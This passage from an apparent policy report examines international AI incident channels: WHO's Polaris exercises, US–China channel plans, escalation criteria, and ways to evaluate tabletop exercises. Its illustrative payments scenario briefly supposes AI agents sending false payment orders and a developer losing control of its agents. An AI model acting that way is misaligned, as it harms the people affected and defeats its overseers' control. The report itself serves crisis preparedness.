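WHO has since run a more practical exercise, Exercise Polaris, in April 2025. More than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and networks spent two days responding to a fictional virus, according to *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025). The exercise was the first test of the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework that WHO launched in 2023 to connect countries' emergency staff and help countries send experts to one another.

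Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026, this time with a bacterium as the pathogen. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that more than 600 health emergency experts from 26 countries and territories took part, along with 25 partner agencies. Each country activated its real emergency coordination structure, according to Emergency Services Ireland's *Simulated Response Exercise Prepares for Tomorrow’s Emergencies* (2026). This made Polaris II much closer to a functional exercise than to the discussions in New York and Washington.

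During Polaris II, an emergency manager in Brazil who needed help had to request it through the channels Brazil would use in a real pandemic, so participants could discover and correct an address that sent messages to the wrong office. Event 201's players could recommend better coordination between governments, but they couldn't check whether messages would reach the right office.

Having 600 experts take part looks more useful than Clade X's audience of 150, because it averages about 23 for each country or territory, enough to include several of the people who would be on duty in an emergency. Some countries also took part more than once. Colombia played in 2025 and again in 2026, and PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026) lists it among five participating countries from the Americas. Changing the pathogen from a virus to a bacterium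 also makes it harder for participants to settle into planning for only one disease.

Polaris depended on governments already having emergency structures to activate and a framework that linked them. Most governments have neither for AI, so an international AI exercise like Polaris would have to start smaller, perhaps with duty officers trying to reach one another without advance notice.

The evidence for Polaris comes mainly from its organisers, and the number of participants doesn't measure how well they did. WHO could make a stronger case by publishing the faults that players found in 2025 and reporting whether they remained in 2026. Colombia's staff, for instance, could say whether a request that stalled in the first exercise went through in the second.

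## Turning an exercise into working contacts and agreed procedures

When the payments exercise ends at 13:00, Belmark's officials know they have no phone number for Corvia's police. Somebody could find it in an afternoon, but by the next morning everyone is back at their usual work. Unless one person has the job of finding the number, Belmark still won't have it when a real attack comes. Britain's health department lost most of the lessons of Exercise Alice this way.

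### The first six weeks

An exercise between governments should produce five lasting results. The deadlines here are suggestions, but most of the work is small enough to finish while people still remember why it matters.

| What the governments need | When | In the payments exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A date for the next test | Before anyone goes home | Duty officers will ring each other without warning during one agreed fortnight |
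| A contact list | After one week | The night number of Corvia's cybercrime police, and the name of the officer in charge |
| An owner and a date for each gap | After two weeks | A named official at Belmark's central bank will find out by 1 March whether the clearing house can shorten its one-day notice rule |
| Agreed words for kinds of incident and response | A draft after six weeks | "Suspend" means for up to 24 hours, and "withdraw" means until further notice |
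| Escalation thresholds | A draft after six weeks | The existing two-country rule, plus any case that the game showed it would miss |

The British inquiry's deadlines of three and six months are reasonable for public documents about a large national exercise, but too long for sharing contact details such as phone numbers.

The contact list should give offices as well as names, because an office's number still works after its head has moved to another job. The name helps because people are quicker to trust a caller they have met. Each entry should also state what the contact can do without asking anyone else. Corvia's central bank, for instance, could answer Belmark's call but couldn't release the records. The list should include a second way to reach each contact, preferably over a different network, in case of an emergency like the one in Robot Insurgency.

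Every gap needs one owner, even if it lies between two governments. If the action plan reads "Belmark and Corvia will improve the sharing of payment records", each government will wait for the other to begin.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China announced an incident channel and left most of these details for later. In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

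SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. An American duty officer could take "super intelligence" to cover only the most advanced models, while a Chinese colleague expects a warning about any faulty system that crosses a border. This may not matter, since each side knows roughly what the other means, but a one-line definition in a shared glossary would settle it.

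Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the plan in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and said the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release.

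EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a repost from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had called for the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report one. It is mildly encouraging that people in both countries have identified nearly the same gaps.

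Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) describes a dispute between China and the United States over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, with China unwilling to let one side set the definition. It adds that no Chinese office has clearly taken charge of the channel. These claims are plausible but not established, since they come from a commentator rather than a negotiator.

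#### A ship that nearly got boarded

Huxiu also retells a CNN report about an AI error that could have caused a crisis. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The two governments' negotiators discussed the channel two days after CNN published the story, but neither government has connected the channel to the episode.

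An incident channel that carried only warnings might not have helped, because the Americans didn't know they were having an AI incident while they believed the report, and they had little wish to tell Beijing once they found the mistake. But China could have used the channel to ask why American aircraft were heading for its ship, which might have made somebody check the report sooner. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, and asking a question shouldn't require proof that AI is involved.

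#### A line inside the trade talks

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This arrangement helps because the trade negotiators were already on their eighth round, which gives the officials in charge of AI a reason to keep meeting.

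However, it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who see the new curbs as a threat to a fragile détente. The AI line will have to stay open and staffed even if the trade talks stop, and the two governments could agree to that now.

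Trade officials also can't explain why a drone fired. The two militaries hold separate crisis talks, and their working group met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times (2026). Wu reported that the governments have also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. They still have to decide which line would carry a call about a malfunctioning AI weapon. Otherwise one government may call the Treasury while the other expects the call at the defence ministry.

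#### The November talks

It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article doesn't mention the incident channel or a separate meeting of officials. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as a November event and reported no result.

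Officials may have met privately, and may have settled some of the open questions without announcing it, since a government has good reasons not to publish its duty officer's phone number. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a good occasion to confirm that each side has named an office.

### Deciding when to call

The term "serious incident" is too vague to guide a duty officer in the middle of the night. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a more exact test to start from, with eight criteria and three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that the incident needs no international response.

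The assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard. The assessor also records how confident the answer is.
2. Do the rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses? If so, discard.
3. Did a model help somebody towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, leave the developer's control? Did the developer lose control of the system? Any of these means escalate at once, even if no harm has followed yet.
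4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and does the harm reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require other countries? If the harm is also severe, escalate.
7. Could permanent damage in one country have effects in another?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries? If so, alert.

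An incident that crosses borders without doing severe harm can also lead to an alert. If nothing in the process triggers a response, the incident is discarded.

The third criterion borrows from WHO's rules, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox because waiting to count victims would make the disease harder to contain. The fourth comes from DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which requires firms to count incidents with the same cause together.

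#### The payments crisis again

Gomez and colleagues didn't test a payment failure, so the answers below are only an illustration. They depend heavily on who answers and when.

| | Delmora, 06:00 | Arland, 06:00 | All four countries, 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials know | AI agents are sending false orders, and wages are missing | Osprey's maker says some of its agents in Delmora are behaving oddly | Payments are failing everywhere |
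| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 2. Do the rules exclude it? | No | No | No, unless somebody calls it a military attack |
| 3. Has a developer lost control? | Can't tell | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| 4. Is there a shared cause? | No other cases known | No other cases known | Probably |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | Not yet | Can't tell | Probably |
| 6. Does containing it need other countries? | Can't tell | Yes, because the agents are abroad | Yes |
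| 7. Could it do permanent damage abroad? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes, if a bank collapses |
| 8. Was it a near miss? | No | Can't tell | No |
| Outcome | Alert at most | Alert, or escalate if the company has lost control | Escalate |

By 11:00 the answer is easy, and the four governments' rule about payment failures in two or more countries gives the same result. The criteria are more useful at 06:00, when Arland and Delmora each have half of the information. If they shared it, they might escalate up to five hours before the two-country rule applied. After the exercise, the four governments could add a second rule, under which a developer's report that it has lost control of its agents counts as an emergency even if only one country has suffered.

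They would then have to agree what "lost control" means. The company told Arland only that its agents were behaving oddly, which a nervous company might say about almost any problem. Kestrel, Corvia's open-weight model, raises a different problem because its developer gave up control by releasing it. If criminals used Kestrel for the attack, the same wages would be missing even though nobody had lost control of an AI system.

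Numerical thresholds are easier for a duty officer to apply. The DORA thresholds that Gomez and colleagues list include more than 100,000 affected clients, effects in at least two EU countries and a disruption of more than 24 hours. Delmora's central bank could probably estimate the number of clients by breakfast. The 24-hour threshold would not help, because the governments have to decide about Osprey by 18:00 on the first day.

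#### What the criteria miss

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Discarding cases where AI involvement is unconfirmed makes sense for an office that handles reports in normal times, but it could be dangerous in an emergency, because governments may take days to find out whether AI is responsible. If the American players in Robot Insurgency had applied the first criterion strictly in their first turn, they might have discarded the attack just when a call to Beijing would have been most useful.

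The cargo ship case shows a problem with the second criterion. The outcome is "discard" if the rules exclude military uses, but "alert" if they don't, because the event then counts as a near miss. Gomez and colleagues don't propose any exclusions and leave them to existing law, so the United States and China would have to negotiate them.

Severity is also hard to score. Gomez and colleagues put the Grok deepfakes at level 4 or 5 when taken together, but below level 4 in every individual category of harm. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently, and suggest that tabletop exercises with a wider range of participants would help check the results.

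### What a joint exercise could settle

The two governments could start with a sorting exercise, which needs no elaborate scenario. Each delegation gets one-page descriptions of the same ten incidents. For each incident, the delegation privately writes down whether it would call the other government if the incident happened at home, and whether it would expect a call if the incident happened in the other country. The delegations then compare answers.

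Suppose they agree on six of the ten. For three others, China would expect a call that the United States wouldn't make, and for the last, the reverse is true. The negotiators can then argue about four concrete cases, which is easier than arguing about the word "serious". The delegations could also sort the incidents at home and exchange answers, as in parallel play. Xiao Qian's list of subjects for US–China cooperation, reported by aisafetychina, included shared terminology, communication about incidents, and scenario exercises. Sorting incidents would contribute to all three.

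The ten incidents from Gomez and colleagues would be a convenient set of cases if the first were changed. It is a spying campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, and a Chinese delegation would probably spend much of the session denying it.

An exercise can't answer every open question about the channel:

| Open question | What a joint exercise could show | What negotiators have to decide |
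|---|---|---|
| Who staffs the channel? | Which offices a caller needs in the first hour | Which ministry owns the line and keeps someone awake at night |
| What triggers a message? | Which incidents both sides would report anyway | Whether reporting is a duty, and whether military incidents count |
| What follows an alert? | How long an answer takes and what the recipient asks | Whether a recipient may use the information against the sender, and what happens if a government stays silent |

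The hardest of these to agree on could be how a recipient may use the information. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who is thinking of reporting a faulty model will wonder whether Americans will use the report to argue for stricter chip controls. Players can reveal this worry in an exercise, but only their governments can promise not to use reports this way, and the promise may be hard to believe.

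The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive. A first message could contain only the time, the type of system, the countries affected and a number to call back. An exercise would show whether that is enough for the recipient to do something useful.

### Channels that governments test

Countries have had working contacts and agreed procedures for nuclear accidents for decades. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted two conventions under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border, and the other sets out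 how countries can ask for help.

The IAEA tests the arrangements through three levels of exercise, called ConvEx. ConvEx-1, the smallest, checks whether national contact points receive a message and respond promptly. ConvEx-2 tests particular tasks, such as filling in the right forms or handling a request for assistance. ConvEx-3 is a full rehearsal, held every three to five years. The 2017 round simulated an accident at Hungary's Paks plant and involved 82 countries and 11 international organisations. The 2025 round simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant, lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries.

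Organisers of AI exercises should copy the small tests first. An AI version of ConvEx-1 would need no scenario, no travel and hardly any secret information. A duty officer would send a message marked as a test, and the organisers would record how long each government took to reply. They could run one every few months and save exercises as large as ConvEx-3 or WHO's Polaris until the contact points reply reliably.

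The nuclear system works partly because neighbouring countries can measure radiation, so a government that hides an accident will probably be found out. AI has no equivalent check. The developer usually sees the danger first and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, has the least reason to report it. Governments can only pass on warnings they receive, so an AI channel will depend on what each country requires its own companies to report, however well governments communicate with each other.

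The United Nations runs a directory of cyber contacts that more closely resembles an AI channel. It opened in May 2024 and lists diplomatic and technical contact points nominated by governments, more than 100 of which joined within about a year. UN staff regularly send test messages, known as ping tests, to check that the contact details still work. In 2025 they also held a simulation exercise so that the contacts could practise using the directory.

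Having two kinds of contact is sensible because an engineer may be able to stop an attack but not speak for the government, while a diplomat can speak for it but may not understand the attack. Governments could also use the directory for the first AI incidents, since many would look like ordinary cyberattacks at first. But joining the directory is voluntary, and a reply to a ping test shows only that somebody is reading the messages.

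### Why contacts fail

#### Nobody answers

In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed in China without permission. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, spent hours trying to reach someone who would talk to him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing refused.

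The refusal in 2023 was a political decision, and no number of test calls would have prevented it. A government may stay silent because it is angry, its leaders haven't agreed on a position, or it doesn't want to appear to accept the other side's account. The channel's rules can make silence a little less likely by separating acknowledgement of a message from the reply to it. The duty officer would confirm within 15 minutes that the message had arrived and say when to expect an answer. A junior officer could do this without permission because it commits nobody to anything. The caller would at least know that the channel was working.

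#### The contact can't act

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Each side may have sent capable people but no one who could answer the other's questions.

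Governments can check for this in an exercise by requesting something from a contact instead of only greeting them. In the next payments test, Belmark could ask Corvia's police for a single harmless record. If the officer has to consult three departments, the contact list should include the department that approved the request.

#### The list goes stale

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. The State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American side also disappeared, so a list of offices would not have been enough to maintain contact.

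Responsibility for the AI talks between the United States and China had moved to different agencies by 2026. In Geneva two years earlier, the National Security Council and the State Department had led for the United States, and a department of the foreign ministry had led for China. By 2026, the US Treasury Secretary was in charge on the American side, and China's commerce ministry was announcing the first dialogue as part of the trade talks. An official using a contact list from Geneva might have reached someone with no responsibility for AI.

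Officials who are leaving can introduce their successor to their counterpart in a final ten-minute call. Busy officials are likely to forget this unless it is on the same handover form as returning their building pass. Governments also need a fallback for when a whole office closes, such as an embassy official whose job includes finding out who has taken over its work.

The next test should be hard enough to expose these problems. The caller should ring the office at night and ask for something small, and preferably should never have met the person who answers. If two strangers can handle the request, the contact no longer depends on who attended the exercise.

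## Judging whether an exercise built contacts and shared expectations

A successful test call at night shows that a contact works, but the governments might have exchanged phone numbers without the exercise. To credit the exercise, organisers need to know what changed because of it.

The case for joint exercises depends on five things happening, and any of them can fail:

| What has to happen | What would show that it did |
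|---|---|
| Players learn how the others would respond | They predict the others' responses better than before, and improve more than similar officials who didn't play |
| They meet people they can reach later | They can name someone in each government who answers and can act |
| This survives their return to the office | They still predict well, and still use the contacts, six months later |
| It reaches those who decide | Their bosses and duty officers can make the same predictions, or a written procedure has changed |
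| It changes what governments do | Call logs show earlier warnings or quicker agreements than in similar cases without an exercise |

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, a figure invented for illustration, all five would happen only about 17% of the time. Later steps don't always depend on earlier ones, since a working phone number can help a duty officer who has no idea what the other side will do. But an organiser who has measured only the first step shouldn't claim that the exercise achieved the last.

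### What players learn

Most research on the effects of exercises comes from health services. In 2017 a team led by Skryabina reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers, 65 of them American. Participants generally knew more about emergency plans afterwards and felt more competent. They also tended to understand their partners' roles better, which is fairly close to having shared expectations. But only a few studies looked at long-term effects or at a real emergency, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted.

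Newer research hasn't helped much. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on how to run better exercises. The search found 15 suitable studies, eight of them already in the 2017 review. Ten described a single exercise, usually drawing on a participant survey and the organisers' own reflections. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

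Surveys taken straight after an exercise tend to be flattering. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that a pandemic tabletop exercise had left them better prepared. They may have been right, but people could also agree because they had enjoyed the day.

Participants can also become more confident without learning more. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors worked through a simulated disaster. Their scores on a knowledge test went from 63% to 64%, while their self-reported confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. All 13 people who answered the later survey agreed that the exercise was an effective way to teach. With so few responses, the researchers could have missed a modest gain in knowledge, but a survey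 that asked only about confidence would have made the exercise look very successful.

Research on unofficial diplomacy has a similar gap. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) reviews studies of dialogue between groups in conflict, including problem-solving workshops, where influential people from both sides analyse their conflict and look for solutions together. Most dialogues seem to have changed how participants thought and felt about each other, usually increasing trust and empathy. These changes are worth having, but they don't ensure that participants' expectations of each other are accurate. In the payments crisis, an official from Belmark could come to trust Corvia's police chief and still be wrong about how quickly Corvia would release bank records.

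### After the players go home

Fisher and colleagues found contradictory evidence on whether attitude changes last. In some studies the gains disappeared after participants returned home, especially if the conflict continued. Researchers have run few randomised trials, so it is often hard to tell how much a dialogue changed people in the first place.

Medical training has the same problem with follow-up. *Preparing clinicians for practice* covers 23 articles on simulations of hospital on-call work, and in 22 of them researchers measured confidence only immediately before and after the simulation. In the other, they asked again six months later, when the students had become doctors. Their confidence was lower than it had been straight after the simulation, despite their real experience. The drop may not be bad news, since they had perhaps discovered how hard the job was, but it means that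 a score taken on the day is a poor guide to later confidence.

Players also have to pass on what they learned. Scholars of Track 2 talks call this transfer, and have mostly studied it through single cases. Participants close to decision-makers have better access to them, but the political scientist Herman Kraft pointed out that this closeness also discourages critical thinking. Cuhadar found that the United States and other mediators played a key part in carrying ideas from Israeli–Palestinian workshops into official negotiations. The organisers of a joint exercise could similarly brief ministers themselves, instead of leaving it to the players.

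Ideas that reach only one side are less likely to influence negotiations, and in an emergency they could do harm. Suppose the players from Belmark and Corvia agree that neither government will cut the other off without calling first. Belmark puts this in its crisis manual, but Corvia's players never mention it to their bosses. In the next crisis, Belmark waits for a call that Corvia's leaders don't know they are supposed to make.

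Organisers can reduce this risk before anybody leaves. In *Searching for Common Ground*, Kaufman has workshop participants prepare for their return while they are still together. In the payments exercise, each delegation could use the last half hour to draft a one-page note to its minister and show it to the other three delegations.

### A real emergency two months later

The best evidence that an exercise affected a real response comes from Manchester. In March 2017 the city's health services held two exercises on mass-casualty attacks. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, and in Exercise Socrates staff practised in real time with simulated patients. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

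*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the other 50 did (3.61 against 3.06 out of 5). The two groups didn't differ reliably on the other 17 ratings, which covered their own performance, the clarity of their roles, communication and equipment. The difference in training is unlikely to be due to luck (p = 0.001), even allowing for the 18 comparisons made.

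The people who had trained felt better trained but didn't report doing a better job. The exercises may still have helped, because the two groups worked side by side. If someone who had played Socrates organised the operating theatres well, everyone there benefited, and that wouldn't show up in the comparison.

The interviews are more encouraging. One participant recognised people from Socrates that night, and they told each other, "okay, we've done this." A new plan set out how many casualties each hospital should take, so ambulance control didn't have to ring round for beds. One interviewee said managers used the plan only because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Another interviewee had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and believed this saved lives.

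This is good evidence that an exercise can help, but Skryabina and colleagues overstate it by calling it "strong objective evidence". It depends on the memories of people who chose to answer a survey, and some of the players had been keen to take part in the exercises. The attack also came only two months after the exercises and closely resembled the Socrates scenario. One responder wondered whether things would have gone as well after six months.

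The Manchester responses are also a reason to prefer practice to talk. Of the 28 people who had played Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Three of those five had attended both. But everyone involved worked in one country's health system, under one plan.

There is less evidence about exercises involving several governments. Countries that had taken part in regional health exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. This is the closest result to the claim made for joint AI exercises. But the countries were judging themselves, and governments that join regional exercises may already cooperate well.

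### Can a game show how people would really behave?

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that wargames come closer to real decisions than surveys do, because players are often experts, become absorbed in the crisis, deal with other people, and face the results of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, welcomes the idea but points out that a game can be closer than a survey and still not close enough, since players who know the crisis is simulated may not think like ministers who fear that a city will be destroyed.

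Some researchers have tried to run wargames as proper experiments. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that this requires organisers to assign players to conditions at random, change one thing at a time, repeat the game, record what players do and avoid steering them. Ordinary seminar games almost never meet this standard, because organisers hardly ever repeat them with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions.

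SIGNAL, a game about three invented nuclear powers, was designed to be played many times. Researchers have collected data from more than 400 games, but as Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* points out, there is no set of real nuclear wars to compare them with. A large sample shows more clearly how people play SIGNAL, but it doesn't show whether leaders would act the same way.

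*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a more directly useful experiment, in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams played the American side of a US–China crisis. The organisers told some teams that a new AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied whether they described its crew as well or poorly trained. In the next move, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia, and China either escalated or tried to maintain the status quo.

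The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on the teams' choices, though with about 12 teams for each combination of the two, the researchers could have missed small effects. China's behaviour did affect the teams' choices, but the organisers had scripted it because no Chinese team was playing.

Replacing the script with a real opponent would have made the game harder to analyse. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way trade-off between realism, player engagement and results that researchers can use. A scripted enemy makes it easy to compare teams but weakens the consequences of their choices. Players can also still treat invented countries as real ones. On SIGNAL's map, they tended to play the large country at the top as Russia, although it wasn't labelled that way.

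Using students as players would make a game much easier to repeat. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) describes one way to check whether they are good substitutes for professionals. Researchers gave the same computer simulation to 38 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, and 29 master's students with none. A comparison like this can test skill at managing a company's defences. Students are also useful for trying out a scenario, but even those who play as well as officials are poor sources on how a government would respond, because they don't know details such as how long their finance ministry takes to approve an emergency loan.

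### What critics get right

The artificial stakes are much less of a problem for predictions about procedure than for predictions about escalation. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that simple simulations can teach hospital staff many of the same things as full-scale exercises, including communication and teamwork. Participants can use a phone number they got during an exercise in a real crisis, and it will still help them to know that Belmark's clearing house needs a day's notice. The exercise is a less reliable guide to how angry Corvia's president would be after a real attack.

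Organisers can also build their own conclusions into an exercise. Tecott notes that umpires often work under time pressure, out of the players' sight and with goals of their own, and sometimes steer the game toward the outcome they want. An organiser who wants players to leave believing in hotlines can easily arrange for the hotline to resolve the crisis. Intelligence Rising had a version of this problem, since its designers also ran the games and reported the results. Having outsiders write and score the test would remove much of this problem.

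Selection bias is harder to deal with. People who agree to play with a rival are probably readier to talk than their colleagues, so their friendly relations afterwards are weak evidence that the exercise helped. Organisers could choose players by lot from willing officials, which would allow a fair comparison with those not chosen. This would not show how an exercise affects officials who refuse to take part, one of whom may be in charge during a crisis.

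Players may also learn to distrust each other. According to research that Fisher and colleagues review, contact between hostile groups works best when people have equal status, work together on a common task and have the support of their institutions. A wargame instead gives players opposing tasks. The Indian players who were shocked by Pakistani reactions were not reassured by the experience.

Accurate bad news is useful. If Corvia would treat a cut-off as an attack, Belmark should know before it cuts anyone off. Contact can also improve how people behave without making them like each other more. In one study cited by Fisher and colleagues, classroom contact between religious groups had little effect on prejudice, but it made participants more generous and reduced discrimination. But a player who comes home with an accurate but gloomy view of Corvia may still argue against taking its calls.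 Organisers should therefore measure players' willingness to call separately from how accurate their views are.

### A test for the payments exercise

The four governments could find out with fairly little effort whether their exercise improved the players' expectations. They would measure those expectations outside the game, so that the game itself could stay as messy as it needs to be.

Each government names six suitable officials and draws lots to pick three who play. The other three only read the briefing. An outsider then writes six short incidents that don't appear in the game. In one, a developer loses control of an AI agent during a test, but nobody outside the company has been harmed yet. For each incident, a government has four possible first responses: call the others within an hour, call them within a day, say nothing unless asked, or publicly accuse somebody.

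Before the exercise, officials who would handle such incidents, but who won't play or read the briefing, write down what their government would do. An outsider keeps these answers sealed. If the players wrote the answers, a good score might show only that they had learned how other players talk. Governments can still lie in the sealed answers, and rivals may have reason to, so the test measures only knowledge of what governments say they would do.

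Each group of three predicts the responses of the other three governments to all six incidents, which makes 18 predictions. It does this before the exercise and again afterwards, without seeing the answers in between. The readers are there because people may improve simply by thinking about the same questions twice. These scores are invented:

| Government | Players before | Players after | Readers before | Readers after | Extra gain from playing |
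|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 7 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Belmark | 8 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Corvia | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Delmora | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Total out of 72 | 30 | 44 | 29 | 35 | 8 |

Guessing would give each group 4 or 5 correct predictions. The players gained 14 correct predictions in total, and the readers, who did not play, gained 6. The best estimate of the game's effect is the difference of 8, or two per delegation.

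That result is hopeful, but the evidence is weak. The 72 predictions aren't 72 separate tests, because each group of three people made 18 of them together. There are only four comparisons, one for each government. If playing made no difference, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the players one time in 16, or about 6%. Even that result would miss the usual 5% threshold. If the governments ran the exercise again with new people, they would have eight comparisons, and seven or more would favour the players by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

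The organisers should also look at which answers improved. If most of the new correct answers were about Belmark, the players may have learned only a single fact about its notice rule, which they could have learned from an email. To find out whether a game works better than an ordinary meeting, the governments would need a third group that spends the same half day talking without a scenario.

Asking each group how sure it is of its answers would reveal false confidence. Suppose the players were on average 50% sure of their answers before the exercise and got 42% right. Afterwards they are 85% sure and get 61% right. They have learned something, but the gap between their confidence and accuracy has grown from 8 points to 24. This overconfidence may make them more dangerous in a crisis than they were before the exercise, even though they know more.

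Six months later, the organisers repeat the test with six new incidents and fresh sealed answers. They also give it to the players' bosses and to duty officers who took no part. If the players still do well but the duty officers do no better than the readers, the players remembered the lessons but did not pass them on.

At the same time, the organisers ask all 24 players and readers whom they have contacted in the other three governments, what they asked for and whether they got it. A contact counts only if the other person confirms it. Anyone who has changed jobs stays in the count, because job changes are one way that governments lose contacts.

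Suppose 5 of the 12 players have used a contact, compared with 2 of the 12 readers (also invented). Players would lead by at least that much roughly one time in five by chance, so the organisers should pay more attention to what the calls were about. Four calls to arrange the next exercise would mean little compared with one call in which Corvia's police released a payment record to Belmark.

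## Dividing effort between standing contacts and crisis preparation

Suppose Belmark's foreign ministry can spare one official for AI emergencies, or about 200 working days a year. The official could spend that time building up contacts abroad, preparing for the negotiations that would follow a disaster, or working on a treaty to limit dangerous AI before one happens. A larger ministry has the same choice with more staff. The choice is harder if AI may become far more capable within a year or two, because the official may not have time to do these jobs one after another.

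### The case for steady contact

Governments need to build trust before an emergency. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and letting them develop into a crisis channel. An official who has discussed routine incidents with a foreign counterpart is better placed to judge the next one.

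In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on a 1998 agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries hold regular talks on safety at sea. They think such talks survive if they are regular, narrow and of practical use to both sides.

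The best example of contacts working is from autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Trump would start a military crisis before the US election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, used the defence telephone link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) partly credits Track 2 talks, which had passed the Chinese worry on to the Pentagon.

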